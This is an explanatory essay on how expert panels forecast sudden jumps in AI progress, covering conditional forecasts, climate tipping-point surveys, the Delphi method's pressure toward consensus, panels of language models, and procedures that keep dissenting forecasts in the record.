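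Separating the parts also showed where people disagreed. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. A single growth forecast would have mixed the two together.

However, conditional forecasts don't measure cause and effect. In LEAP's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts forecast losses from cybercrime under slow and rapid progress up to 2030. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion given slow progress and $70 billion given rapid progress. But the forecasts for 2026 already differed, at $25 billion and $31 billion, though the survey took place in the middle of that year. Panellists who imagine rapid progress by 2030 presumably imagine a different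 2026 too. The gap between the two forecasts therefore includes everything they expect to accompany rapid progress.

Organisers can chain conditions into a tree, where each branch gives the probability of an event given the events before it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built such trees on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked which earlier events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then forecast each event and said how their view on extinction would change if it did or did not happen. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

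The method is biased against jumps, though. Interviewees could propose only events they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming an earlier event in the tree. The measure of informativeness also weights the size of each change of mind by its probability. Suppose a jump has a 2% chance of happening and would raise someone's estimate of a risk by 30 percentage points. Their average change of mind, counting the small drop if no jump comes, is about 1.2 points. For an event with a 50% chance that would move the estimate by three points either way, the average is 3 points. That ranking makes sense for choosing what to monitor, but a panel about jumps would have to deliberately keep the unlikely branches.

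In METR's pilot, one condition removed most of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about a threefold acceleration. When asked to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median probability from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. A condition based on day-long research tasks had little effect, because many participants already expected AI to pass that test by 2027.

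A conditional forecast can't be checked if its condition never occurs. If the eight panellists are right that a jump has a 5% chance, their forecast of 85 given a jump can be tested in only one such exercise out of 20. Long horizons make this worse. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on the extinction study, pairs the final question with four of the earlier events and runs until July 2100. Panels that want to learn how good their members are at conditional forecasting need several conditions that will probably be settled within a year or two.

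### Tipping points in the climate

Climate scientists face a similar problem with tipping points, where a little extra warming could produce a disproportionate change. Models may miss these changes, and Lam and Majszak (2022), in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, note that researchers also tend to discard simulations that show abrupt changes. AI forecasters who extrapolate a smooth trend have a simpler version of this problem, because a smooth trend contains no jumps.

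Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, questioned 52 experts individually between October 2005 and April 2006. Their main results cover five events, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. They defined each event by its end state; for the Amazon, at least half of the present forest had to turn into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland. Since an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, they asked for the probability that warming would trigger the change by 2200, and defined "trigger" as making the change inevitable.

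Experts gave these probabilities for three corridors of future warming, so they didn't have to forecast the warming itself, which depends on emissions and is outside an ice-sheet specialist's expertise. They could also answer with a range, such as "between 0 and 60%" if they found the evidence very thin. About a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale. Experts could instead refuse to give a probability and state why, which they did in 21% of responses. Nine of the 52 experts gave no probabilities.

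The ranges were wide and scattered but still informative. Almost every expert's probabilities rose with the amount of warming. Under high warming, a majority gave each of the five events a lower bound of at least 10%, and at least 50% for Greenland and the Amazon. Kriegler's team calculated from the lower bounds that the chance of triggering at least one of the five events is at least 16% for warming of 2 to 4 °C above the 2000 level, and at least 56% for warming above 4 °C.

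An AI panel could copy most of this design. It could define a jump by its end state, ask about it under several levels of future spending on computing, and leave the forecast of spending to people who know the industry. However, the precedent is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody will be able to score most of the tipping-point forecasts for a very long time. AI also has no equivalent of global temperature, a single quantity that everyone accepts as the main driver. Lam and Majszak observe that later research on tipping points often relies on a few such elicitations. If only one panel ever asks about AI jumps, later research could rely on its numbers in the same way.

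### Whether asking raises the answer

When the eight panellists gave a jump 5%, they may have revealed a belief that their bell curves did not show. They may also have felt that a question about a jump deserved an answer above zero. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that experts in their own survey may have given some events a positive probability just because the questionnaire mentioned them. Recent news can also raise estimates. *The odds of tipping*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, suggests that some high estimates for the West Antarctic ice sheet reflected recent findings that inland glaciers sped up after ice shelves broke apart. A panel that answers a week after a striking AI release could react in the same way.

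Asking for ranges partly solves this problem. An expert can express concern with an upper bound above zero and doubt with a lower bound of zero, which is why Kriegler's team concentrated on the lower bounds. Suppose the eight say "0 to 10%", the first dissenter "95 to 100%" and the second "0 to 2%". Averaging the bounds gives a panel estimate of about 10% to 18% for the chance of a jump. Anyone reporting this range should tell readers that the lower figure comes entirely from the first dissenter.

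The format of the answer may matter even more when probabilities are small. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave 1 in 15 million. Murphy reasonably regards this as a special difficulty of measuring low probabilities, but a 5% chance of a jump may be low enough to present the same difficulty.

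Breaking a jump into pieces can raise or lower the forecast. If organisers list four independent routes to a jump and a panellist gives each one 5% to avoid dismissing it, the implied probability of a jump is about 19%. If they describe one route in four stages and the panellist gives each stage 50%, it is about 6%. Either figure may differ from the answer the panellist would have given if asked directly.

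Organisers can measure some of these effects on their own panel. They could ask a random half about the jump before asking for the probability of each range of scores, ask the other half only for the probabilities, and compare how much probability the two halves put on the top range. Ten panellists would be far too few for this comparison, but LEAP has more than 300.

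## How feedback between rounds moves a panel toward its middle

In a Delphi study, the organisers show panellists a summary of the panel's answers and then ask the same question again. Anyone who forecast a jump learns that most of the panel did not, and has to decide whether that is a reason to change the forecast.

### The classical procedure

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that at first worked mainly on defence. McKiernan (2007) dates RAND's "Project Delphi", a study of the best way to use groups of experts, to the early 1950s. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the method to a group of logicians and mathematicians at RAND who ran experiments on how well groups of experts could predict. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey writes that he and Olaf Helmer added feedback between rounds in 1953. He guessed in 1969 that well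 over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned.

Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four necessary features of a Delphi procedure: anonymity, repetition, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Panellists answer on private questionnaires, so nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or lose face by changing an answer. Between rounds, a facilitator decides what the panel sees of its own answers. At the end, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the last round as the panel's forecast, so the panellists never have to agree. Dalkey thought the statistical summary protected against pressure to conform, because opinions could still differ widely at the end.

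In the first round of a classical Delphi, the panellists say which issues they think matter, without a list of questions to guide them, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. In the second round they answer it with numbers, and the facilitator sends them the median and quartiles of the answers. In the third round they can revise their numbers, and the facilitator may ask anyone whose answer is outside the quartiles to explain, still anonymously, why they disagree with the majority. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

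Most studies shorten this procedure. They drop the open first round, repeat the questions only once or twice, and often don't ask for explanations. The open round is useful for forecasting jumps because panellists can propose a question about jumps if the organisers haven't thought of one.

The usual summary can hide a small minority completely. On the panel of ten, the median and both quartiles are 40, because the eight identical answers fill the middle of the list. The two dissenters find out that they are far from everyone else, but the eight don't find out that anyone disagrees with them.

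### A simple model of convergence

Suppose that each panellist moves a fixed share *w* of the way from their own estimate toward the value that the organisers show:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × value shown.

A panellist with *w* = 0 ignores the feedback, and one with *w* = 1 adopts it completely. The table compares two kinds of feedback for a panel of ten in which everyone has a *w* of 0.3.

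| Round | The eight, shown the median | The two, shown the median | The eight, shown the mean | The two, shown the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 95 | 40 | 95 |
| 2 | 40 | 78.5 | 43.3 | 81.8 |
| 3 | 40 | 67.0 | 45.6 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 58.9 | 47.2 | 66.1 |

If the organisers show the panel its median, the eight forecasters already at the median don't move. The dissenters move 30% of the remaining distance towards it in each round, and by round four they forecast 59. The median stays at 40 throughout, so anyone who follows only the median will miss this shift. The mean falls from 51 to 44, so publishing the last round's mean would not show what the dissenters first believed.

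If the organisers show the mean, all ten panellists drift toward 51. They end up agreeing on a number between the two camps' forecasts, and one that none of them believed at the start.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suggest a way to set *w* from each person's confidence. They ask how many others in the group a person expects to beat and divide that number by the size of the group. The result is the weight on the person's own estimate, and *w* is the remainder. In a panel of ten, a dissenter who expects to beat seven colleagues has a *w* of 0.3. One who expects to beat all nine has a *w* of 0.1 and is still at 80 in round four.

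Real panellists behave less regularly than this model. In Dalkey's experiments, the chance that someone would change an answer rose almost linearly with the answer's distance from the median, up to about twice the quartile's distance, and became erratic beyond that. An unexpectedly large number of people also moved straight to the nearest quartile. A panellist who forecasts a jump will usually be in the erratic region, so the model predicts poorly what any one dissenter will do.

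### What the RAND experiments found

Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread of answers usually narrowed from round to round, mainly between the first and the second, and that accuracy rose where researchers could check it. In the model, the spread also narrows most at the first revision, because people who close a constant share of their distance from the panel's middle each round make their largest move first.

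His 1969 report describes experiments from the previous year. The participants were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They estimated facts they were unlikely to know but could reason about, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds they saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. The second-round median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further from it on 51, and unchanged on 80. None of the 11 groups had more medians move away from the truth than toward it.

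Feedback reduced the error slightly, but it narrowed the spread by a larger proportion, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average, so the spread was a rough guide to how wrong the median might be. Anyone who used the narrower second-round spread to measure the group's uncertainty would have been overconfident.

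One proposal is to tell each panelist only their percentile among the first-round answers, without revealing the median. A panelist with a high forecast would learn that most colleagues had given lower ones but would have no number to move toward.

Participants might also have improved just because they thought about the question twice. Dalkey tested this with two groups that answered again without seeing any summary. Their medians improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16, while a comparison group that saw the summary improved on eight and got worse on five. He took this as clear evidence that the feedback mattered, though the counts are small. But Rowe and Wright cite two experiments from the 1980s in which groups that received feedback did no better, or did worse, than groups that only answered again. They suspect that the feedback contained too little information, since studies of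 this kind mostly show people averages and nothing else.

Overall, the comparisons that Rowe and Wright reviewed favour Delphi. It was more accurate than the plain average of estimates from people who never interact in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in one. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, and some of the advantage over plain averages may come from giving people a second chance to think.

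It is also unclear how well the results of such studies apply to forecasts of AI. The students' questions had answers at the time, and each student knew something relevant. Dalkey considered long-range forecasting at best a matter of opinion, which he placed between knowledge and speculation, and "possibly worse". The closest test he describes is Campbell's experiment, in which graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices, and those of students who worked in any way they liked were more accurate for two. But short-range forecasts of economic indices mostly require judging a regular series, which is the easy case for a panel. None of these experiments tested whether a Delphi helps when the series is about to jump.

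### The dispute over social influence

Lorenz and colleagues concluded in 2011 that seeing other people's answers made participants agree more and feel more confident without making their estimates more accurate. As Gürçay and colleagues describe the experiment, participants estimated quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, over five rounds. They saw a summary of their group's answers for some questions, every answer for others, and nothing new for the rest.

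Gürçay and colleagues were surprised by this and ran their own experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. It had three conditions, each with 92 to 96 undergraduates, who answered 16 questions twice. In one condition they worked alone. In the other two, groups of eight to ten people saw one another's estimates and discussed each question online for 90 seconds before answering again. Those who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question. Those who talked improved significantly on 12 of the 16, and their answers moved closer together on nearly all of them. Confidence did not rise consistently. The team then reanalysed the data from the 2011 experiment with their own accuracy measure and statistical tests, and found that social influence had helped there too.

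The two teams' conclusions are easier to reconcile if one separates individual accuracy from the accuracy of the group's combined answer. Gürçay's team says that discussion improved the combined answers, but the tests behind the figure of 12 out of 16 compare individual errors, which can fall while the combined answer stays the same. Suppose the panel of ten sees its median of 40, and the true score turns out to be 45. The average panellist's error falls from 14 points in round one to 10.7 in round two because the dissenters have moved toward the median, but the median itself is off by five points both times.

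Only the combined answer matters in a published panel forecast, so Dalkey's 89 gains against 51 losses are more relevant than the Pennsylvania result, though they come from an older experiment with less careful controls. The Pennsylvania groups also exchanged arguments, so their experiment is a weak test of the effect of showing panelists only the median.

### Who moves and who holds

Supporters of Delphi argue that convergence should improve accuracy because less knowledgeable panellists adjust toward the median while more knowledgeable ones keep their answers. Gürçay and colleagues attribute this theory to Parenté and Anderson-Parenté, who proposed it in 1987. Dalkey had similarly found that "holdouts", his term for people who kept their first answer, tended to be more accurate from the start than "swingers", who changed theirs. If the swingers then move toward the group average, that average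 moves toward the holdouts, and so toward the truth.

The Pennsylvania experiment seems to support this theory. On 12 of the 16 questions, the person in each group with the best first answer changed it less than the others did. On all 16, the person with the worst first answer changed it more.

But distance from the median could explain most of this. When the median is roughly right, the worst answers are the ones furthest from it, so people who simply move toward the middle will seem to know how accurate their first answers were. Dalkey measured both influences and found that people moved further if their first answer was further from the truth, but that distance from the median had a much stronger effect.

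The explanations predict different things when the middle of the group is badly wrong, because the best answer is then an outlier. This seems to have happened on two of the Pennsylvania questions, which asked what percentage of Americans had paid no income tax in 2009 for lack of income, and what percentage had a pet. The typical first answers were off by about 30 and 23 points, the largest errors among the percentage questions, and discussion did not reduce them. On both questions, the people with the best first answers changed them more than the others did, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Two questions are not much evidence, but a panel that faces a jump would be in the same position, with its best forecasts far from the middle.

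On the panel of ten, eight panellists keep their forecasts and the other two move toward them, which lowers the panel's mean from 51. This makes the mean more accurate if the score turns out to be 40, but less accurate if it turns out to be 95. The panellists behave identically in both cases, so the organisers can't tell from the movement whether convergence has improved the forecast.

The theory is least reliable when a few people hold private evidence. One of the dissenters might work at an AI company and have seen an unreleased model's scores, which they aren't allowed to discuss. This person will perhaps be confident enough to keep their forecast, but that won't change the median. As Dalkey pointed out, a median moves only if someone crosses it. At least three of the eight would have to raise their forecasts for the panel's median to rise, and a summary that shows 40 three times gives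 them no reason to.

A panelist's confidence doesn't reliably indicate private evidence. Dalkey asked students to rate their own answers, hoping that those with high ratings would form a more accurate subgroup, but in every case they did not. Across groups, the correlation between self-rating and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65. The panel may therefore keep the wrong dissenting forecast if a confident dissenter doesn't move and a hesitant one does.

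A second problem arises if most of the panel relies on the same information. Suppose the eight all reached 40 by extending the same published trend chart. If the chart is misleading, they will all be wrong in the same direction. When *n* forecasts have equally large errors, and any two of the errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

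independent forecasts. For eight forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. The dissenters see what looks like eight opinions against their own, but these contain little more information than one. A dissenter who knew this would have much less reason to move.

A dissenting forecast is worth considering even if the dissenter has no private evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. A forecast of 95 may come from a different theory of how AI progresses, which the other panellists could examine if the feedback included rationales.

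### Agreement and stability as stopping rules

According to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a Delphi ends when the panel reaches stability or consensus, or completes a fixed number of rounds. Stability means the answers have stopped changing, even if they are far apart, while consensus means they are close together.

Delphi studies usually stop after a set number of rounds, rather than when the panel agrees. According to the abstract of a 2014 review, in the collection *Sample records for delphi consensus study*, 70 of the studies it covered stopped this way, and agreement played a part in the decision to stop in only 23. Of the 86 that claimed to have reached consensus, only 42 had fixed a threshold beforehand. The most common definition of consensus was a percentage of panellists in agreement, with a median threshold of 75%.

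One more round can greatly change what a panel study finds. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* gives the responses to one statement over three rounds, though the panel was rating its agreement rather than forecasting. In round one, 42% of the panel disagreed with the statement, falling to 20% in round two and nobody in round three. A study with a 75% threshold would have stopped after round two and reported that a fifth of the panel dissented, while one with three fixed rounds would have reported unanimity.

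The rules give equally different results on the panel of ten if the dissenters see the median each time and keep moving 30% of the way:

| Stopping rule | Last round | Dissenters' final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of the panel within five points of the median | 1 | 95 |
| Standard deviation below 10 points | 4 | 59 |
| Nobody moves by more than five points | 6 | 49 |

The 75% rule distorts the forecasts least, because the panel meets it before anyone sees any feedback. But it allows the organisers to announce a consensus at 40 while a fifth of the panel expects 95. The standard deviation rule keeps the rounds going for as long as the dissenters are far from the rest. The stability rule does worst here, because dissenters who move a little each round prolong the process and so have more rounds in which to move. If both dissenters had held at 95, it would have ended the process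 after round two.

Rowe and Wright favour stopping once the answers are stable, and suggest that three rounds of numerical questions are generally enough. They warn that panellists may have fundamental reasons for disagreeing, in which case it would be a mistake to add rounds in the hope of forcing consensus. The evidence on accuracy gives little reason to continue longer. In one study the estimates improved until the fourth round but not afterwards, and in another they improved until the third and then got worse. Panellists also drop out as the rounds go on. If those who leave are tired of being in the minority, the panel will converge even though nobody has changed their mind.

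Recent Delphi studies of AI differ in how much they push panellists to converge. *US primary care in 2029*, a survey on the effects of machine learning on family medicine, describes the method as one in which participants reassess their judgments in light of group trends until they reach consensus. A panel that follows this rule strictly can't report that experts are split. A research agenda by Gruetzemacher and others, also called *Forecasting AI Progress* but separate from the survey of that name, used a two-round Delphi to decide which questions about AI forecasting deserve study. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the second round. They proposed topics in the first round and scored them in the second, so they never saw one another's scores and had no chance to converge. Readers therefore can't judge how much pressure panellists were under just from knowing that a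 study used "the Delphi method".

Readers may give a reported consensus too much weight. *Disciplinary trends* notes that people often treat expert consensus as "evidence" in its own right, but the dissenters on the panel of ten moved toward 40 without learning anything new about the benchmark. Sarma's team argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and considers structured disagreement more important than consensus. A Delphi can supply this information only if the organisers stop before the disagreement disappears or keep the answers from earlier rounds.

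### Panels of language models

Language models can now serve as the panelists, which makes it easy to run many rounds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built such a panel to estimate probabilities for a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use. It had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy had one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and gave the probability of an event. The program then showed every copy the individual answers and a statistical summary, and prompted it for a new answer. It stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

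The team tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all of which opened after the model's training data ended. The panel's final probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and, by the team's measure, better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events that they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. But someone who gives every event the same probability can also be well calibrated, if that probability matches how often the events happen overall. The team also compared only the panel's final probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether the rounds of feedback helped.

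Barrett and colleagues found that the panel tended to be wrong more often on questions where its members disagreed more. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), but it matches what Dalkey saw in the first round of his experiments. If the result holds up, disagreement among the copies is a sign that the forecast is more likely to be wrong, and a program that repeats the question until the disagreement is small loses some of that information.

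The final forecast also favours copies that don't change their answers. The program weights each copy by the inverse of the standard deviation of its answers across rounds, on the grounds that consistent forecasters are more credible. In the panel of ten, the eight who never move have a standard deviation of zero and therefore infinite weight, so any working version would need a cap. The dissenters would lose influence twice, first by moving toward the median and then by getting a low weight because they moved. A dissenter would have to ignore all feedback to count as much as one of the eight.

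A panel of this kind also takes the problem of the shared trend chart to an extreme, because all 50 copies were trained on the same data. That data can't include an unreleased model's scores, and the roles and the randomness in the copies' answers add variety but no new evidence. Barrett's team suggests combining the approach with human experts, who would see the models' predictions and reasons and could add recent information. This could bring in private evidence. But the human panellists would then have one more number to move toward, from a model with no information about events after its training.

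## Procedures that keep minority views in the record

The published result can include a forecast of a jump only if someone who expects one joins the panel and stays to the end. Organisers have more control over who joins and stays than over what panellists believe.

### Who joins

The people with the best early evidence of a jump probably work at the companies that would produce it, and they are hard to recruit. Murphy and colleagues report that 18% of the people in LEAP's target group worked at a top AI lab, but only 8% of those who answered the first survey did. The organisers listed 1,640 industry professionals, of whom 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with 96 (11%) of the 881 people on the policy list.

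LEAP corrects for this by weighting the answers. The weights raise the labs' share from 8% to 16%, so a lab employee's answer counts on average about 2.2 times as much as anyone else's. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that takes risks from AI seriously, were 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents, and the weights lower their share to 12%. The weighting did not substantially change LEAP's results.

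That is reassuring about the median, which a small group can hardly move anyway, but less so about minority views. Weighting works only if the lab employees who answer think like those who don't. If the people who have seen an unreleased model's scores are too busy to take part, doubling the weight of their colleagues' answers won't add what they know.

A small panel can also miss a view by bad luck. If a share *q* of the field holds it, a randomly chosen panel of *n* people includes nobody who does with probability

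(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 5% of a field holds a view, a randomly chosen panel of ten has a 60% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a panel of 20 has a 36% chance. If the people who hold it are half as likely as others to accept the invitation, the chance for a panel of ten rises to 77%. Rowe and Wright recommend panels of five to 20 people with varied expertise, partly because experiments with groups of three to 11 found no clear effect of size on accuracy. This is sensible advice for an ordinary forecast, but organizers of a panel that small need to recruit dissenters deliberately if they want to include their views. They then can't use the number of dissenters on the panel to estimate how common the view is in the field.

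### Whether dissenters leave more often

The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, and by 4% from the second to the third. *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a 2025 protocol for a medical Delphi, says that researchers generally accept losses of up to 20%, although there is no strict threshold. By that standard LEAP's early loss was slightly high. But these percentages don't show who left, and losing just the two dissenters on a panel does more harm than losing a quarter of its members at random.

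Many researchers suspect that panellists who disagree with the majority are more likely to drop out of a Delphi study. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011) warn of this possibility in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, but they do not test it, and most Delphi studies publish too little for anyone else to do so. Of the 15 studies they reviewed, six reported the share of panellists who completed every round, and none reported the results for every item in every round.

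The few studies that checked whether dropout was linked to panellists' views found mixed but mostly reassuring results. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, only 38 of 74 panellists returned for the second round, but their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of the people who left. *Development of a Standardised System to Classify Injury-Inciting Circumstances in Football* lost two of 12 panellists, whose average scores were within the range of the other panellists' scores. Of the nine people who left the panel in *Beyond the canvas* after the first round, five cited a lack of time, three cited personal reasons and one had lost interest. But in *Development and Validation of the Midwifery Interventions Classification for a Salutogenic Approach*, the midwives who dropped out had a lower opinion of the quality of care than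 those who stayed.

These panels all dealt with health or education. Comparing average scores is a poor way to look for dissent, because a panellist who rates half the items far above the median and half far below can have an ordinary average. Organisers should instead compare how far from the median the first answers were for people who left and people who stayed. Even a panel of ten can sometimes be large enough. If it has two dissenters and they are the only people who leave, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 45. If only one person leaves and is a dissenter, the probability is 1 in 5, which is very weak evidence that dissenters are more likely to leave.

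Organisers can make this comparison only if they know who has left. In *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use*, seven of 21 participants left after the first round, and the researchers could compare their professional backgrounds with those of the other 14. The later rounds were anonymous even to the researchers, so they couldn't check who left after that. Giving each panellist a code number known only to the facilitator would have allowed the check and still kept the answers private from colleagues.

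Another protocol, *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, invites everyone to the second round, even those who didn't answer the first, and repeats the analysis with people from only one of the rounds. The organisers of a forecasting panel can also carry forward the last answer of anyone who leaves and mark it as old. Otherwise, if the two dissenters on the panel of ten resign, the organisers will report unanimous agreement on 40.

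### Reasons in place of numbers

In the classical Delphi, only panellists whose forecasts fall outside the quartiles have to explain them. On a panel of ten with two dissenters, those two get all the extra work, and they can avoid it by moving their forecasts inside the quartiles. The other eight don't have to give reasons, so the panel may never find out that they all extended the same trend chart. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone to explain, since people with similar forecasts may have different reasons.

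Rowe and Wright (1996) found evidence in an experiment that reasons are better feedback than averages. They asked people to make forecasts and then revise them. Between rounds, one group saw nothing new, one saw means and medians, and one saw other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members were less inclined to change their forecasts than the others were, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy.

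Showing panelists only arguments suits minority views, since dissenters then have no middle value to move toward. But the evidence is thin. Boje and Murnighan's experiment, one of those from the 1980s in which feedback failed to help, included written arguments, though Rowe and Wright think the task was too difficult for any feedback to work. Neither experiment shows what happens when most of the panel turns out to be wrong.

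Written reasons can also tell people where the majority is. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that some pressure to agree remains in Delphi even though panellists are anonymous, and that confidence can act as a signal of status when it isn't a valid sign of expertise. A facilitator could therefore cut phrases like "as most of us know" and list each argument once, however many people made it. The panel of ten might then see three lines:

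- The published trend leads to a score of about 40.
- The trend has already broken, and the published chart uses the old rate.
- A new training method will produce a single large gain.

The eight who agree would share one line of the sheet, and each dissenter would have a separate line. Preparing such a sheet takes time. In *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment*, Belton, MacDonald and colleagues make feedback a separate step in their six-step guide to running a Delphi, after the steps on panellists, software and question wording.

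### Discussion without a search for agreement

Reasons on paper still leave room for misunderstanding, because nobody can ask the writer what they meant. The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe how it works:

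1. Each person researches the question and answers it alone. For the probability of an event, they give a lower bound and an upper bound and only then a best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't act as an anchor for the bounds.
2. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers.
3. The group discusses them, online or in person, to share evidence and settle what the words in the question mean.
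4. Each person gives a second answer anonymously.
5. The organisers combine the second answers with a formula of their choice.

The group doesn't try to agree, and the organisers record the differences. A dissenter may have to defend a forecast in front of colleagues, but nobody sees whether they stick to it afterwards.

Hanea's team developed IDEA in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten answered questions about world events, most of which had an outcome within 12 months. The team found that the correlation between members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. This is encouraging, although the questions were about individual events and the tournament did not single out sudden breaks from a trend.

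It is unclear whether talking improves accuracy more than written feedback does. Rowe and Wright reviewed six comparisons between Delphi and a similar method in which panellists talk before making their private second estimates. The method with talking was more accurate in two, Delphi was more accurate in one, and there was no notable difference in the other three.

Discussion doesn't move everyone toward the middle. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* covers two online panels in which 55 people rated items, saw the group's answers, discussed them and rated again. They moved 28% of the responses toward the group median and 19% away from it. The 19% doesn't show that dissenters became firmer in their views, because someone who starts at the median can only move away from it.

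IDEA protects dissent until the last step, where organisers who publish only a median would hide it again.

### Reporting the disagreement

A policy Delphi is designed to find disagreement, so that a decision-maker can see the policy options and the arguments for each. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used one to study European AI governance in 2024. The researchers tested their questions at a round table in Brussels and invited 203 experts, of whom 29 took part. They designed the first of the two rounds to identify the issues on which the experts disagreed most, such as the risks of AI and the need for a European industrial policy. The researchers warn that few people from industry answered, so a policy Delphi can also miss the views of a whole group.

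Dissent-based versions of Delphi go further and sort panellists into clusters with similar answers. Each cluster's answers and reasons form a separate scenario. For the panel of ten, the report would describe one scenario in which the best score is about 40 and another in which it is about 95, with the number of panellists who hold each view.

Engineers who estimate earthquake risk use a more formal procedure, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published it in the 1990s. An SSHAC study is meant to represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible views. The centre has most of the weight, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range includes less likely views that experts can still defend. Some experts act as proponents and argue for their own models. Others act as evaluators, who must set aside their own preferences and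 give each model a weight.

On the panel of ten, the dissenters would be proponents, and an evaluator who found their case defensible but unlikely might assign a 10% weight to a score near 95. The advantage is that evaluators have to consider the minority view and explain the weight they give it. But a jump by its nature has no track record, so evaluators who consider a view defensible only if it rests on a well-tested model could exclude the minority view entirely.

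For a study published in 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate experts one at a time about quantities such as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They published the experts' probability distributions side by side in a chart, without combining them. One expert's range for that warming was much lower and narrower than the rest. Averaging would have reduced this to slightly more probability at the low end, but the chart showed that one expert disagreed strongly with the others.

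Side-by-side charts work well for 10 or 20 people but not for LEAP's 339 experts. A large panel can instead publish the share of its members above some threshold, as LEAP did for FrontierMath. The median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, but Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%. Sinha's team also recommends reporting the distribution of answers, because the percentage in agreement doesn't show how strongly the minority feels. Only seven of the 15 studies in their review reported it for the final round.

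### When two camps work together for eight weeks

Organisers may hope to avoid reporting a split by having the two sides talk for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The resulting report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, covers 22 participants who disagreed about the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

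Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were concerned experts, recruited through the project's funder and the Effective Altruism community. Both groups' task was to find cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. For eight weeks they read, forecast, wrote to one another and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

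| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but it is unclear how much of that came from the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention that AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since GPT-4 came out.

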